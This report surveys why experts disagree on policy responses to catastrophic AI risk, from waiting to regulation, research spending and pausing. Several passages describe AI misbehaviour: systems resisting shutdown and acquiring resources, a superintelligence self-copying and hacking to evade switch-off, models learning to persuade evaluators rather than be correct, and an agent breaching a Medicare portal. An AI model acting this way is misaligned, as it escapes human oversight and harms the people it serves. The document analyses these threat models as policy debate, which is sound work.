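# Policy responses to AI risk, from no present action to large-scale research, and why experts disagree

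## What the disagreement is about

AI experts disagree about how to respond now to the possibility that much more capable systems will one day cause a disaster as bad as human extinction. Some think no special effort is worth making yet. Others want rules and preparations like those governments already apply to other technologies, or research programmes costing several percent of national income, or a deliberate slowdown in AI development. Many of these people recommend different policies even though they accept the same basic account of the danger. That danger is mainly loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. This report discusses misuse, such as a terrorist group designing a pathogen with AI, where a position depends on it.

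Worry about AI risk is about as old as the computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than a hundred experts contributed, notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. The worry took a long time to become respectable. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), writing in 2014, observed in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that mainstream academic opinion still did not consider artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at or above human level across a wide variety of tasks) a serious threat.

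In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two of the most cited living computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Leaders from Meta did not sign. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The statement proposes no policy, funding or date, so people who disagree about those could all sign it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that within two weeks the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited it as the warning of "scientists and experts",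 overlooking deep divisions among them.

AI has become much more capable since then. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days, directing hundreds of other AI agents, and it does 41.3 percent of the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index at least as well as a human professional. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with proof-checking software the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

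### Terms

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers. A virus that killed fifty million people would not be one, because the survivors could rebuild. Sotala and Yampolskiy use the looser word "catastrophic" for anything that might do serious damage worldwide and kill ten million people or more.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that sat in the same place in every level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The agent could still navigate well, but it had learned to go to that place rather than to get the coin. Both habits earned the same score during training, so the researchers could not have detected the mistake from the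 score. Misalignment can also come from the feedback itself. In another experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often.

*Safety research* is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. The priorities in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include ways to assess the risk of losing control of a system and ways to verify that a finished system works as its designers specified. *Capability research* is work meant to make AI systems able to do more. For example, letting a model use extra computing power on intermediate steps before it answers brought large gains in mathematics and programming.

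A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, for instance, a group of forecasters expects AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a slow (or "soft") takeoff, people can still interact with and correct the systems along the way. Sotala and Yampolskiy call a takeoff "hard" if an AI takes effective control of the world within a few years or less. Earlier writers had used the word only for takeoffs lasting months, but Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that even a few years might be too little time for society to react. They also argue that a slow start should not be reassuring. If human insight is the bottleneck in AI development and machines do their share of the work almost instantly, progress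 runs at 1/*h* times the original speed, where *h* is the fraction of the original work that humans still do. Automating half the work therefore doubles the pace, while automating 99 percent multiplies it by a hundred, with most of the increase coming from the last few percent.

*Tractability* is how much a given amount of extra effort would reduce a risk. In a hypothetical example, if a billion dollars of research would cut a 2 percent risk to 1 percent, the risk is highly tractable. If the same billion would leave it at 2 percent, the money is better spent on something else, however frightening the risk is.

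### What most participants accept

Most people who know the arguments accept three claims. AI far more capable than humans is possible, and someone will probably build it one day. It may well be misaligned unless its developers take special care. And a misaligned system that capable could be very dangerous.

The claim about misalignment follows from how developers make these systems. They don't write the goals by hand. They train a network until its outputs score well, and they cannot fully predict how it will behave. Sotala and Yampolskiy credit Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom with the further argument that a misaligned system would be dangerous and not just useless. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and a system can't pursue its goal once it is switched off, so systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources and resist shutdown. The argument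 doesn't require the system to be hostile to humans. It doesn't strictly require superhuman intelligence either, because software can copy itself, and many well-coordinated copies could gain a lot of economic and political influence.

Bengio and colleagues stress that for a capable AI system with bad goals to cause harm, someone must also deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so, for example with access to cloud computing or a power grid. A customer-service chatbot has few such opportunities.

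All three claims contain a "may", a "could" or a "probably", and much of the dispute is about how likely they are. Two people can accept all three and still disagree widely about the risk. For example, again with invented numbers, one person might give a 90 percent chance that someone builds such AI this century, a 60 percent chance that it is then misaligned, and a 50 percent chance that a misaligned system causes an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives 27 percent. Another person might give 90, 20 and 10 percent, which multiply to 1.8 percent.

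Some people reject the claims outright. Fisher and Severini contrast "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, with "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. They count among the skeptics the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn, who think intelligence may be something only biology produces. The physicist David Deutsch, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, argues that human minds are already universal reasoners, so superintelligent machines will never exist. Searle's kind of objection matters less for policy than it may seem, because loss of control depends on what a system can do. A machine could plan and act well enough to cause trouble even if it isn't truly intelligent. Deutsch's objection bears more directly on the danger, but machines that merely thought much faster than people would still have a large advantage.

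### The questions that divide them

People who accept the shared claims still disagree on the following questions. Any of them can be a *crux*, a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger dispute.

- How likely is an existential catastrophe from AI? Some experts find extinction plausible. Others think AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Surveys and forecasting studies have found estimates that lie very far apart.
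- How soon could it happen? Two groups who published rival essays in April 2025 set out their differences together in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The *AI 2027* forecasters expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade. Their opponents expect gradual, year-on-year improvement of the familiar kind. Extrapolation has a poor record in both directions, as two cases in Fisher and Severini show. The historian Henry Adams started from the growth of coal extraction and expected technological progress to approach infinity by 2025. Theodore Modis fitted a flattening curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off around 72 percent, and in the United States it is now about 92.
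- How hard is misalignment to fix? If it is easy, companies will fix it in the ordinary course of making products that work. If it takes decades of effort by mathematicians, economists and philosophers as well as AI researchers, somebody has to start long before the dangerous systems exist.
- Is research useful now, before anyone knows what those systems will look like? The more they resemble today's models, the more today's experiments will carry over.
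- Will people react in time? That depends on whether there are clear warnings, on the speed of takeoff, and on whether companies and countries in competition with each other can afford to stop and heed a warning.
- How much is it worth spending on a low probability of disaster? Sotala and Yampolskiy compare asteroids. Even at a pessimistic rate of one civilisation-threatening impact per hundred thousand years, the chance in the next century is about 0.1 percent, and most people consider prevention worth studying. But a rule that any conceivable disaster deserves money, however improbable, would have no stopping point, and there is no agreed place to draw the line.

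### The range of responses

The least demanding response is to make no special effort now. Its supporters, including the economist Robin Hanson, would leave the problem to people in the future who can observe the actual systems, perhaps with a few specialists keeping watch in the meantime.

Ordinary policy requires more action, with governments treating AI as they treat other technologies, through audits, liability rules, incident reporting and an agency in charge. It usually includes building *resilience*, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm from any source. Bengio and colleagues mention stronger critical infrastructure and institutions that can respond to novel threats. Much of this would be worth having even if loss of control were impossible.

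Advocates of large research spending want society to spend money directly on reducing the risk. John McGinnis, one of the writers Sotala and Yampolskiy survey, thought governments should fund work on safe AGI and not try to regulate its development. More recently, the economist Charles Jones calculated that it could be worth spending several percent of national income on reducing the risk.

Proposals at the far end of the range would slow or stop AI development. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities to give safety work more time. The same survey describes an early, fairly detailed treaty proposal by Grant Wilson. If a body of experts judged that a line of research gave a "reasonable level of concern", the treaty would require states to regulate or temporarily prohibit it. Such a plan depends on wide cooperation, since a single country that refuses could defeat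 it. Ben Goertzel and a co-author suggested the opposite course, investing in AGI early, while the hardware is still primitive enough to keep progress gradual. On that view, a pause in research could make things worse if chips kept improving in the meantime, because the eventual takeoff would be faster.

The responses can be combined, and most people who want a slowdown also want more safety research. Which responses a person supports depends on how much they think action today would reduce the risk, as well as on how large they think the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent but thinks a modest programme would halve it has a strong reason to fund that programme, while someone who puts it at 20 percent but believes nothing done today would change it has no reason to fund anything.

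### "Not yet" and "never"

Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted proposals into three groups: actions by society, external constraints on what an AI can do, and internal designs that make it safe. The first entry under actions by society is "do nothing", which people had arrived at for different reasons. The cognitive scientists Douglas Hofstadter and Steven Pinker thought AGI was remote. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought ethical concern was too scarce to waste on unlikely scenarios. Blay Whitby argued that machines would have no particular motivation to act against people. Hugo de Garis suggested that human extinction might not matter on a cosmic scale if something more intelligent took humanity's place.

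Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that anyone who ignores the risk completely must be confident that AGI is very remote, that it would pose no major risk, that very little effective work is possible at this stage, or that the destruction of humanity would not matter.

Some people oppose acting now because they think AGI is remote or that useful work is not possible at this stage. Their objection is temporary, even if they set no date for revisiting it. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, for example, held that dedicated efforts could wait but that people should gather more information in the meantime. Others see no need to act at any point, because they think AGI would pose no major risk or would not mind if it replaced us. Faster progress in AI gives them no reason to reconsider, and only an argument about the danger itself or about what is worth preserving could do so.

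The two answers can look identical for years, since both lead to no spending and no rules. But anyone who answers "not yet" has to decide in advance what would count as a signal, and have some way of acting once it comes. They also accept one side of what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

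Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected all four beliefs. They were not neutral, since Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation devoted to this risk, but on timing they argued only that experts' forecasts of AGI disagreed too much for anyone to be sure whether it was near or far away. It is much harder to believe that AGI is very remote now that AI systems are proving the Riemann hypothesis and running engineering work for days at a time. Someone who says "not yet" in late 2026 has to rely more on the argument that research done now would not help much, or that there will still be time to act once the danger is plain.

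## The case for no special effort now

People who see no need for a special effort now give four main reasons. Some say it is too early to do useful work. Others say that the danger is smaller than it sounds, that laws written today would lock in mistakes, or that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. These reasons are independent, and the people who give them disagree about a lot, including how soon advanced AI will arrive. In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who warns against early regulation, gives an 80 to 90 percent chance of superintelligence within twenty years.

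### Too early for useful work

Hanson made the fullest case for waiting in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He agreed that AI would one day be a big part of the world and worth a fair amount of effort, but he objected to starting long before anyone knew much about it.

Hanson argued that it is better to wait until most problems appear in some substantial form, because people will know more by then. In 2019 nobody knew how advanced AI would be structured, how it would fit into the economy or on what terms people would buy it. Waiting also leaves more money to spend on the problem, since savings grow. The case for spending early therefore depends on early action having some special leverage, and Hanson had not seen a convincing argument that it does.

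Hanson asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. They could not have done anything useful. He was arguing against "field-building", or assembling a community of safety researchers well before the problem arrives. In his view, that makes sense only if building the field takes roughly as long as the time until someone needs it. If the two differ by a factor of ten or a thousand, he said, it is "crazy".

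Hanson thought most AI safety work would have to wait for real systems with real faults, as most work on car safety had to wait for car crashes. Engineers can study accidents that have never happened when they have a specific design to examine. The designers of a nuclear plant, for example, consider every possible failure, such as a burst pipe, and every pair of failures, then change the design accordingly. Hanson thought nobody could do this with an abstract description of a future AI system.

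Hanson said the number of people keeping watch in the meantime should never be zero, because somebody has to know enough to judge whether the time has come, but that "a dozen could be fine". He is sometimes reported as wanting about 100, but he mentioned that number loosely, and it is closer to his upper limit than to a target. He might justify 100 if their work also advanced neighbouring subjects such as decision theory. Later in the interview he said that 100 people thinking in general terms about what might go wrong was "probably enough" and that even 10 might do. The figure of 100 excludes engineers who fix faults in existing systems. He also suggested a tracking system, based on expert judgements of how close AI was on particular problems, so that people would know when to start.

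Hanson acknowledged that these arguments fail if AI arrives suddenly. More than a decade earlier, he had debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI might improve so fast, and in one place, that nobody could influence the process once it began. People would have to act before then, and since they couldn't tell when it would begin, they would have to start at once. Hanson called this a "perfectly plausible argument" if one accepts the scenario, which he thought unlikely.

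Hanson's reason was that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that it rarely comes in a few big jumps. Suppose human-level AI is on average two centuries away. If it could arrive in a single jump at any time, the chance is about 1 in 200 every year, and he agreed that a half-percent chance next year would justify doing something. If it needs many small advances, it might come 10 percent sooner or later than expected, but not next year.

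For evidence, Hanson pointed to locomotives, whose speed and efficiency rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and to academic citations, where the few most-cited papers in every field receive a relatively small share of the total. He expected intelligence to work the same way, as a large collection of specialised tools with no single tool that works for everything. He also recalled an analysis that plotted skill at Go against computing power instead of time, which made even AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, look less like a jump.

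The citation evidence is weak. If the pattern is identical in every field, it may reflect how academics cite each other and tell us little about how much any one discovery improved performance. Hanson's account of human evolution also poses a problem for his argument. He held that human brains are only modestly better than chimpanzee brains, but that the improvements happened to cross a threshold that let people accumulate culture. He took this as evidence that intelligence has no single secret, but it is also a case in which small changes to a brain gave one species control of the planet.

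Hanson also favoured waiting because he thought early alarm wastes credibility. Enthusiasts have said for fifty years that the time for space colonisation is now, and people have learned to ignore them. Warnings about robots have a similar history. Experts who say that a pipe will break soon lose the public's trust when it doesn't, but they can say that it could break without that risk. Hanson thought that 100 careful experts would fare better without 100,000 fans shouting alongside them. He gave computer security as an example of a field with experts but no such crowd, though he admitted that most firms there listen to the experts and then ignore their advice.

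### The argument without the century

Hanson's forecast was the premise that later events could most easily undermine. He distrusted surveys in which AI researchers put human-level AI 40 or 50 years away, because people are overconfident about remote, abstract things. Researchers gave dates roughly twice as distant when the question was about most people losing their jobs. He preferred to ask researchers how far their own specialty had come in twenty years and project from their answers, which put human-level AI a century or more away. He said he would be very surprised to meet anyone with broad experience of AI who thought it was close to human level.

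Such people are now easy to find. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) notes that AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take seriously the idea that AI will automate most AI research within a few years. Hanson's own estimate seems to have come down. The notes to a later interview with him, The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming*, list "full human level AI in the next 60-90 years" as a topic, along with an innovation pause lasting several centuries. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) explains that optimists and sceptics still disagree about how close AGI is, but assuming it is "at least a century" away is no longer a safe basis for policy.

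If advanced AI is close, the case for saving money to spend later nearly disappears. At 5 percent a year, money grows about 130-fold in a century but only 28 percent in five years. People will still know more later, but they may have little time left to use what they learn.

The premise about concrete designs still holds, but it now supports action. In 2019 Hanson was happy for people to work on hackers and deepfakes because those problems already existed. Misbehaving AI agents now exist too. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) discusses one built by OpenAI that breached a Medicare portal. By Hanson's rule, engineers should be working on such failures, and a field that somebody may need within ten years is worth building today. Whether the lessons will carry over to much stronger systems is a separate question.

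The argument that innovation is gradual does not depend on the forecast. Progress since 2019 could be a long series of modest improvements, as Hanson expected. But these improvements now come months apart, while the locomotives he cites developed over generations. Gradual progress gives useful warning only if people have time to respond between steps.

Hanson's worry that people would tire of false alarms has been partly tested. Decades of early warnings evidently did not stop the public from listening. In September 2026, after current and former Anthropic employees said they believed AI could wipe out humanity, Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) described AI risk as having "gone mainstream". There has been a backlash, which the campaigner Tyler Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, traces largely to industry insiders and political groups. The backlash's main charge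 is that the people giving warnings are part of a paid influence campaign, which is a different complaint from Hanson's. People could still tire of the warnings if several years pass without a disaster.

One of Hanson's arguments does not depend on timing. In the 2019 interview he said that every generation loses control of its descendants, whose values drift, and that AI does not fundamentally change this. He returned to the theme in *Why not wait on AI risk?* (Hanson 2022). A passage quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* compares fear of AI with older fears about immigrants and about young people who question tradition. If he is right, much of the worry is about change in general. But the comparison won't reassure most people, who see an important difference between having descendants with unfamiliar values and having no descendants.

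### Doubts about the danger

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, thinks fears of extinction are badly overblown. He expects people to design advanced AI as they designed jet engines, improving it bit by bit and making it safer as they go. If someone builds a dangerous system, he thinks other AI systems will be available to fight it. In August 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that he would make AI safe by designing its architecture so that it can act only towards objectives people give it, within hardwired guardrails. The two guardrails he put first were submission to humans and empathy.

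Today's leading language models get their goals from training instead. LeCun regards these models as a dead end, so his reassurance mostly concerns a kind of AI that he hopes will replace them. If dangerous systems are developed from today's models, his design argument doesn't apply, and his reassurance depends on his belief that such systems will never become capable enough to be dangerous.

Guardrails must also capture what people really mean. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a philosophical study of objections that circulate mainly in the media, uses the example of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. A friendly AI works as a countermeasure to a dangerous one only if it is capable enough, deployed in the right place, and itself trustworthy.

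The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker doubts that superintelligence is a coherent idea. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he objects to treating intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

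The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his argument needs only the everyday sense of "smarter". In that sense, he argues, GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3, later models will be smarter still, and at some point they will pass humans. He adds that models which translate better also tend to write better sonnets and forecast political events better, much as mental abilities go together in people and animals. He then reviews Pinker's record. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome GPT-3's failure to add one trophy to two, and in 2023 he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". An internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

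Alexander is right about the trend, and later progress has undercut Pinker's doubts about how far AI could go. Pinker's point about the need for experiments is harder to dismiss. Mathematicians can check a proof without running an experiment, so success in mathematics is little evidence of how quickly an AI could master biology or politics, where it would have to try things and wait for results. Ball makes a related point in his interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. He argues that AI could not take over the world overnight, because fitting it into physical systems means replacing equipment and building infrastructure, which takes decades. This is a strong argument against the fastest scenarios, but a weaker one against an AI that works through computer networks and persuades people to do the physical work.

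Pinker also complains that people who reason about the risk build a chain of abstract reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another", in an email reproduced on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (*Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). The complaint has force, because five independent assumptions that are each 80 percent likely are all true only about a third of the time. But a third is still an enormous risk, and some of the assumptions, such as that AI would keep getting more capable, are now much less dubious than they were in 2023.

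Pinker does not advocate doing nothing, however. In the subtitle of his open letter, he grants that the dangers of AI are real, and in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), he distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. In Hollis Robbins's satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), the fictional judge points out that Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous and want to regulate it without banning it.

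Some sceptics accept that superintelligence could be dangerous but argue that people will have many chances to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "checkpoints" argument. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and co-authors observed in 2023 that an AI would depend on humans for electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated, which leaves many opportunities to reconsider. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice and turn off the computers if an AI tried to exterminate them. By 2023 he saw AI as an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.

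Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are nearly worthless because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons facilities, copy itself to other machines and prepare for any attempt to switch it off. This reply is too quick, because they infer these abilities from their definition of a superintelligence as something far better than humans at almost everything, and Pinker disputes that anything like that can exist. A system only somewhat better than people at most things might well fail at one of these steps.

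Critics are more persuasive about the checkpoint before anyone builds a dangerous system. It works only if people recognise that the next model will be dangerous and everyone able to build it holds back. New abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, and developers understand little of what happens inside them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, but no leading company joined. The checkpoints exist, but using them requires preparation, which is itself a special effort.

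### Too early to write rules

Ball takes the danger more seriously than LeCun. He told Wiblin in September 2025 that AI-assisted bioweapons are a real threat, and he worries about what happens to everyone else if an AI company is ever worth $50 trillion. He was the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and is a prominent sceptic of AI regulation. He thinks governments don't yet know enough to write good rules and that bad rules are hard to undo.

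Open-source AI is Ball's main example. If anyone can download and run powerful models, no single company can dominate, so rules that discourage open release might produce the concentration of power he fears. But he says he doesn't know whether open release would turn out to be terrible. It is similarly unclear how future systems will learn. They might hold enormous amounts of text in working memory, or they might change their own internal settings as they go, and Ball thinks the two would need completely different rules. A regulator set up today could also fall under the influence of professions that want protection from competition, and spend its time defending their jobs.

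He wants more certainty before passing a law than before making a private bet, because a law imposes one group's guess about the future on millions of people. He makes exceptions where the threat is well defined, such as quantum computer attacks on today's encryption, or where specific technical defences exist, as in biosecurity. He also supports transparency requirements and whistleblower protection, which would help in almost any future.

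Ball's view that it was too early to act lasted about a year. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. In 2025 Ball supported its successor, SB 53, which relies mainly on transparency. The new bill was milder, but Ball had also changed his mind about the technology after seeing what "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, could do.

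The lock-in argument is strong against detailed rules based on one guess about the technology. SB 1047 defined the models it covered partly by the computing power used to train them, a measure Ball expects to become outdated. He would rather regulate companies according to how much they spend on research and development. Lock-in is a weaker argument for having no rules at all, because waiting can lock things in too. A company that grows rich while governments wait will have more money and influence to resist later rules. Ball also expects therapists, screenwriters and teachers' unions to win protective AI laws for their own industries. If so, governments that hold back on catastrophic risk will still end up with AI laws, but on other subjects.

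Ball also says that democratic governments are meant to react to problems. Elsewhere in the interview, he says they are best suited to handling catastrophic risks, because markets and insurers deal badly with very unlikely disasters. The two claims are consistent only if a catastrophe gives some warning before it happens. The Nobel-winning economist Roger Myerson (2026) is similarly uncertain about AI's effects but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, he regards all current predictions about its effects on society as informed speculation, and argues for "deliberate caution" in the countries that adopt AI first, since people might otherwise discover the harm too late to prevent it.

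Ball's argument is about laws, so someone could accept all of it and still want governments to spend heavily on safety research, which binds nobody and is easy to stop.

### Distraction from present harms

In June 2023, weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru called the extinction story a diversion promoted by some of the people investing heavily in AI companies. On this view, talk of extinction lets companies look responsible while avoiding questions about biased software, misinformation and lost privacy.

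Critics revived the argument in 2026, citing different harms. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warns that people who blindly believe predictions of extinction will miss real risks, such as economic and social upheaval. Korman thinks the Medicare breach was an ordinary security failure and that AI companies make such failures worse by fixating on a coming "machine god".

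Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into four claims: that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. They find little support for any of these. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than fear does. Executives were powerful in policy debates long before anyone talked about extinction, and in industries such as tobacco they played risks down. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in the same month he vetoed SB 1047. Searches for AI ethics topics and funding for AI ethics groups held steady or grew while concern about extinction rose.

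That is enough to reject the claim that talk of extinction has pushed present harms off the agenda, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Interest in all AI topics rose after ChatGPT, and nobody knows how much more attention bias or privacy would have received without the talk of extinction. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer. The study concedes that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased and toxic material from training data, for instance, helps with present harms but may do nothing about loss of control.

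The accusation that warnings about AI risk are a marketing plan is easier to check. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, in which 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. Their worry can't be a marketing plan, but even sincere worry could draw attention away from other problems.

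Hanson's complaint about attention was narrower and more plausible. He thought very few people are willing to think seriously about the long-term future, and far too many of them had chosen AI. In so small a group, each person who works on AI is one fewer for everything else. National politics has room for more issues, and much of the work on current and future AI risks overlaps. The access controls and monitoring that would have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare portal are also among the first safeguards anyone would want against a more capable agent with worse goals.

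According to another popular argument, which Swoboda and colleagues call the "argument from human frailty", AI could cause a catastrophe only if people were careless, gullible or malicious. On this view, there are already good reasons to guard against all three, so nobody needs to spend much on scenarios in which machines take over. Swoboda and colleagues agree that better habits and oversight would remove many serious risks, but they see a dilemma in the claim that every AI disaster requires human failure. If the claim covers only familiar failings, it may be false, because several research groups could each act responsibly and still produce something dangerous when someone combines their results. If every possible mistake counts as a human failing, the claim is true but useless, because it doesn't identify which mistakes to prevent. Identifying them would require studying the takeover scenarios.

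## The case for ordinary policy and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will escape human control, but they still want governments to do a lot about AI now. They argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*.

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies because both transformed society over decades while people and institutions decided how to use them. They expect AI to follow the same pattern. They see it as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Their forecast describes the median outcome, not a certainty, and they don't try to predict what comes after it.

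### Slow effects and fast attackers

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect the economy slowly because companies must first build products with a new method, people must start using them, and organisations must rearrange their work. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors barely showed up in productivity statistics. The gains came once factory owners redesigned whole factories around production lines.

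Progress is slower still where mistakes can cause serious harm. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, by which point a warning is no use. Self-driving cars have likewise needed over two decades of trial and improvement because developers can't let them learn by crashing, whereas the program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself.

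The broad economic figures have supported this so far. The journalist Derek Thompson noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026) that US growth was average and unemployment below 5 percent, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. But some of the original evidence is out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a study from August 2024 in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Organisations need to change less to use an agent that can take over a whole project than they did to use a chatbot, so the later stages may now go faster.

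An attacker can skip most of these stages. A criminal who wants to hack with AI doesn't have to redesign a factory or satisfy a regulator. As the two explained in a sequel that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, the argument about misuse therefore depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more (the offence-defence balance), and on how far society can shift that balance by strengthening its defences.

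Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of those defences outside the AI model. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write a phishing email, a fake message that tricks an employee into giving up a password. The model can't distinguish the criminal's request from a marketer's, because each step looks innocent and only the criminal knows how the steps fit together. If developers train the model to refuse, it will either turn away honest users or help the dishonest ones anyway. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work no matter who or what wrote the message. The argument is weaker for requests with few innocent uses, such as detailed help with making a pathogen more lethal, because refusing them blocks few honest users.

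### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Thompson accepted much of the economic case but thought the dangers of AI could compel governments to stop companies from selling some products. In reply, Kapoor and Narayanan gave three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention:

- It acts on harm that people anticipate, before anyone has suffered or demonstrated it.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A limit on what AI companies may release, for example, falls on the companies and their honest customers as well as on criminals.
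- It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention doesn't need all three marks to count, but the more it has, the stronger its justification should be. Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary pre-release testing low on this scale and consider US export controls on chips modest. An emergency order that blocked a model because criminals might misuse it would have all three.

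The first mark also covers a lot of ordinary regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices before they hurt anyone, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite its supervision as one of the existing rules that slow AI adoption in risky settings. The second mark fits misuse much better than loss of control. A company is directly responsible if its own system gets out of control, so restricting the company doesn't punish a bystander. If a legislature, after normal debate, passed a licensing law to prevent loss of control, that law would have only the first mark.

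### Nonproliferation and resilience

*Nonproliferation* means reducing risk by limiting who can build or use a dangerous technology. For AI, it could include chip export controls, licences for developers, and bans on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, citing the history of several other technologies.

Nuclear weapons are the most favorable case for nonproliferation, but limiting their spread has still required a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. The limits were at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for AI, since the core techniques are widely known. Advanced chips come closest, because training a leading model takes a lot of them. But unlike uranium, a finished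 model can be copied by anyone.

The US government tried to restrict encryption, which had both good and bad uses. It controlled exports, proposed backdoors so that it could always read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The restrictions would have done a lot of damage if they had lasted. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the history is mixed. After terrorists began using dynamite, Americans accepted a large expansion of government surveillance.

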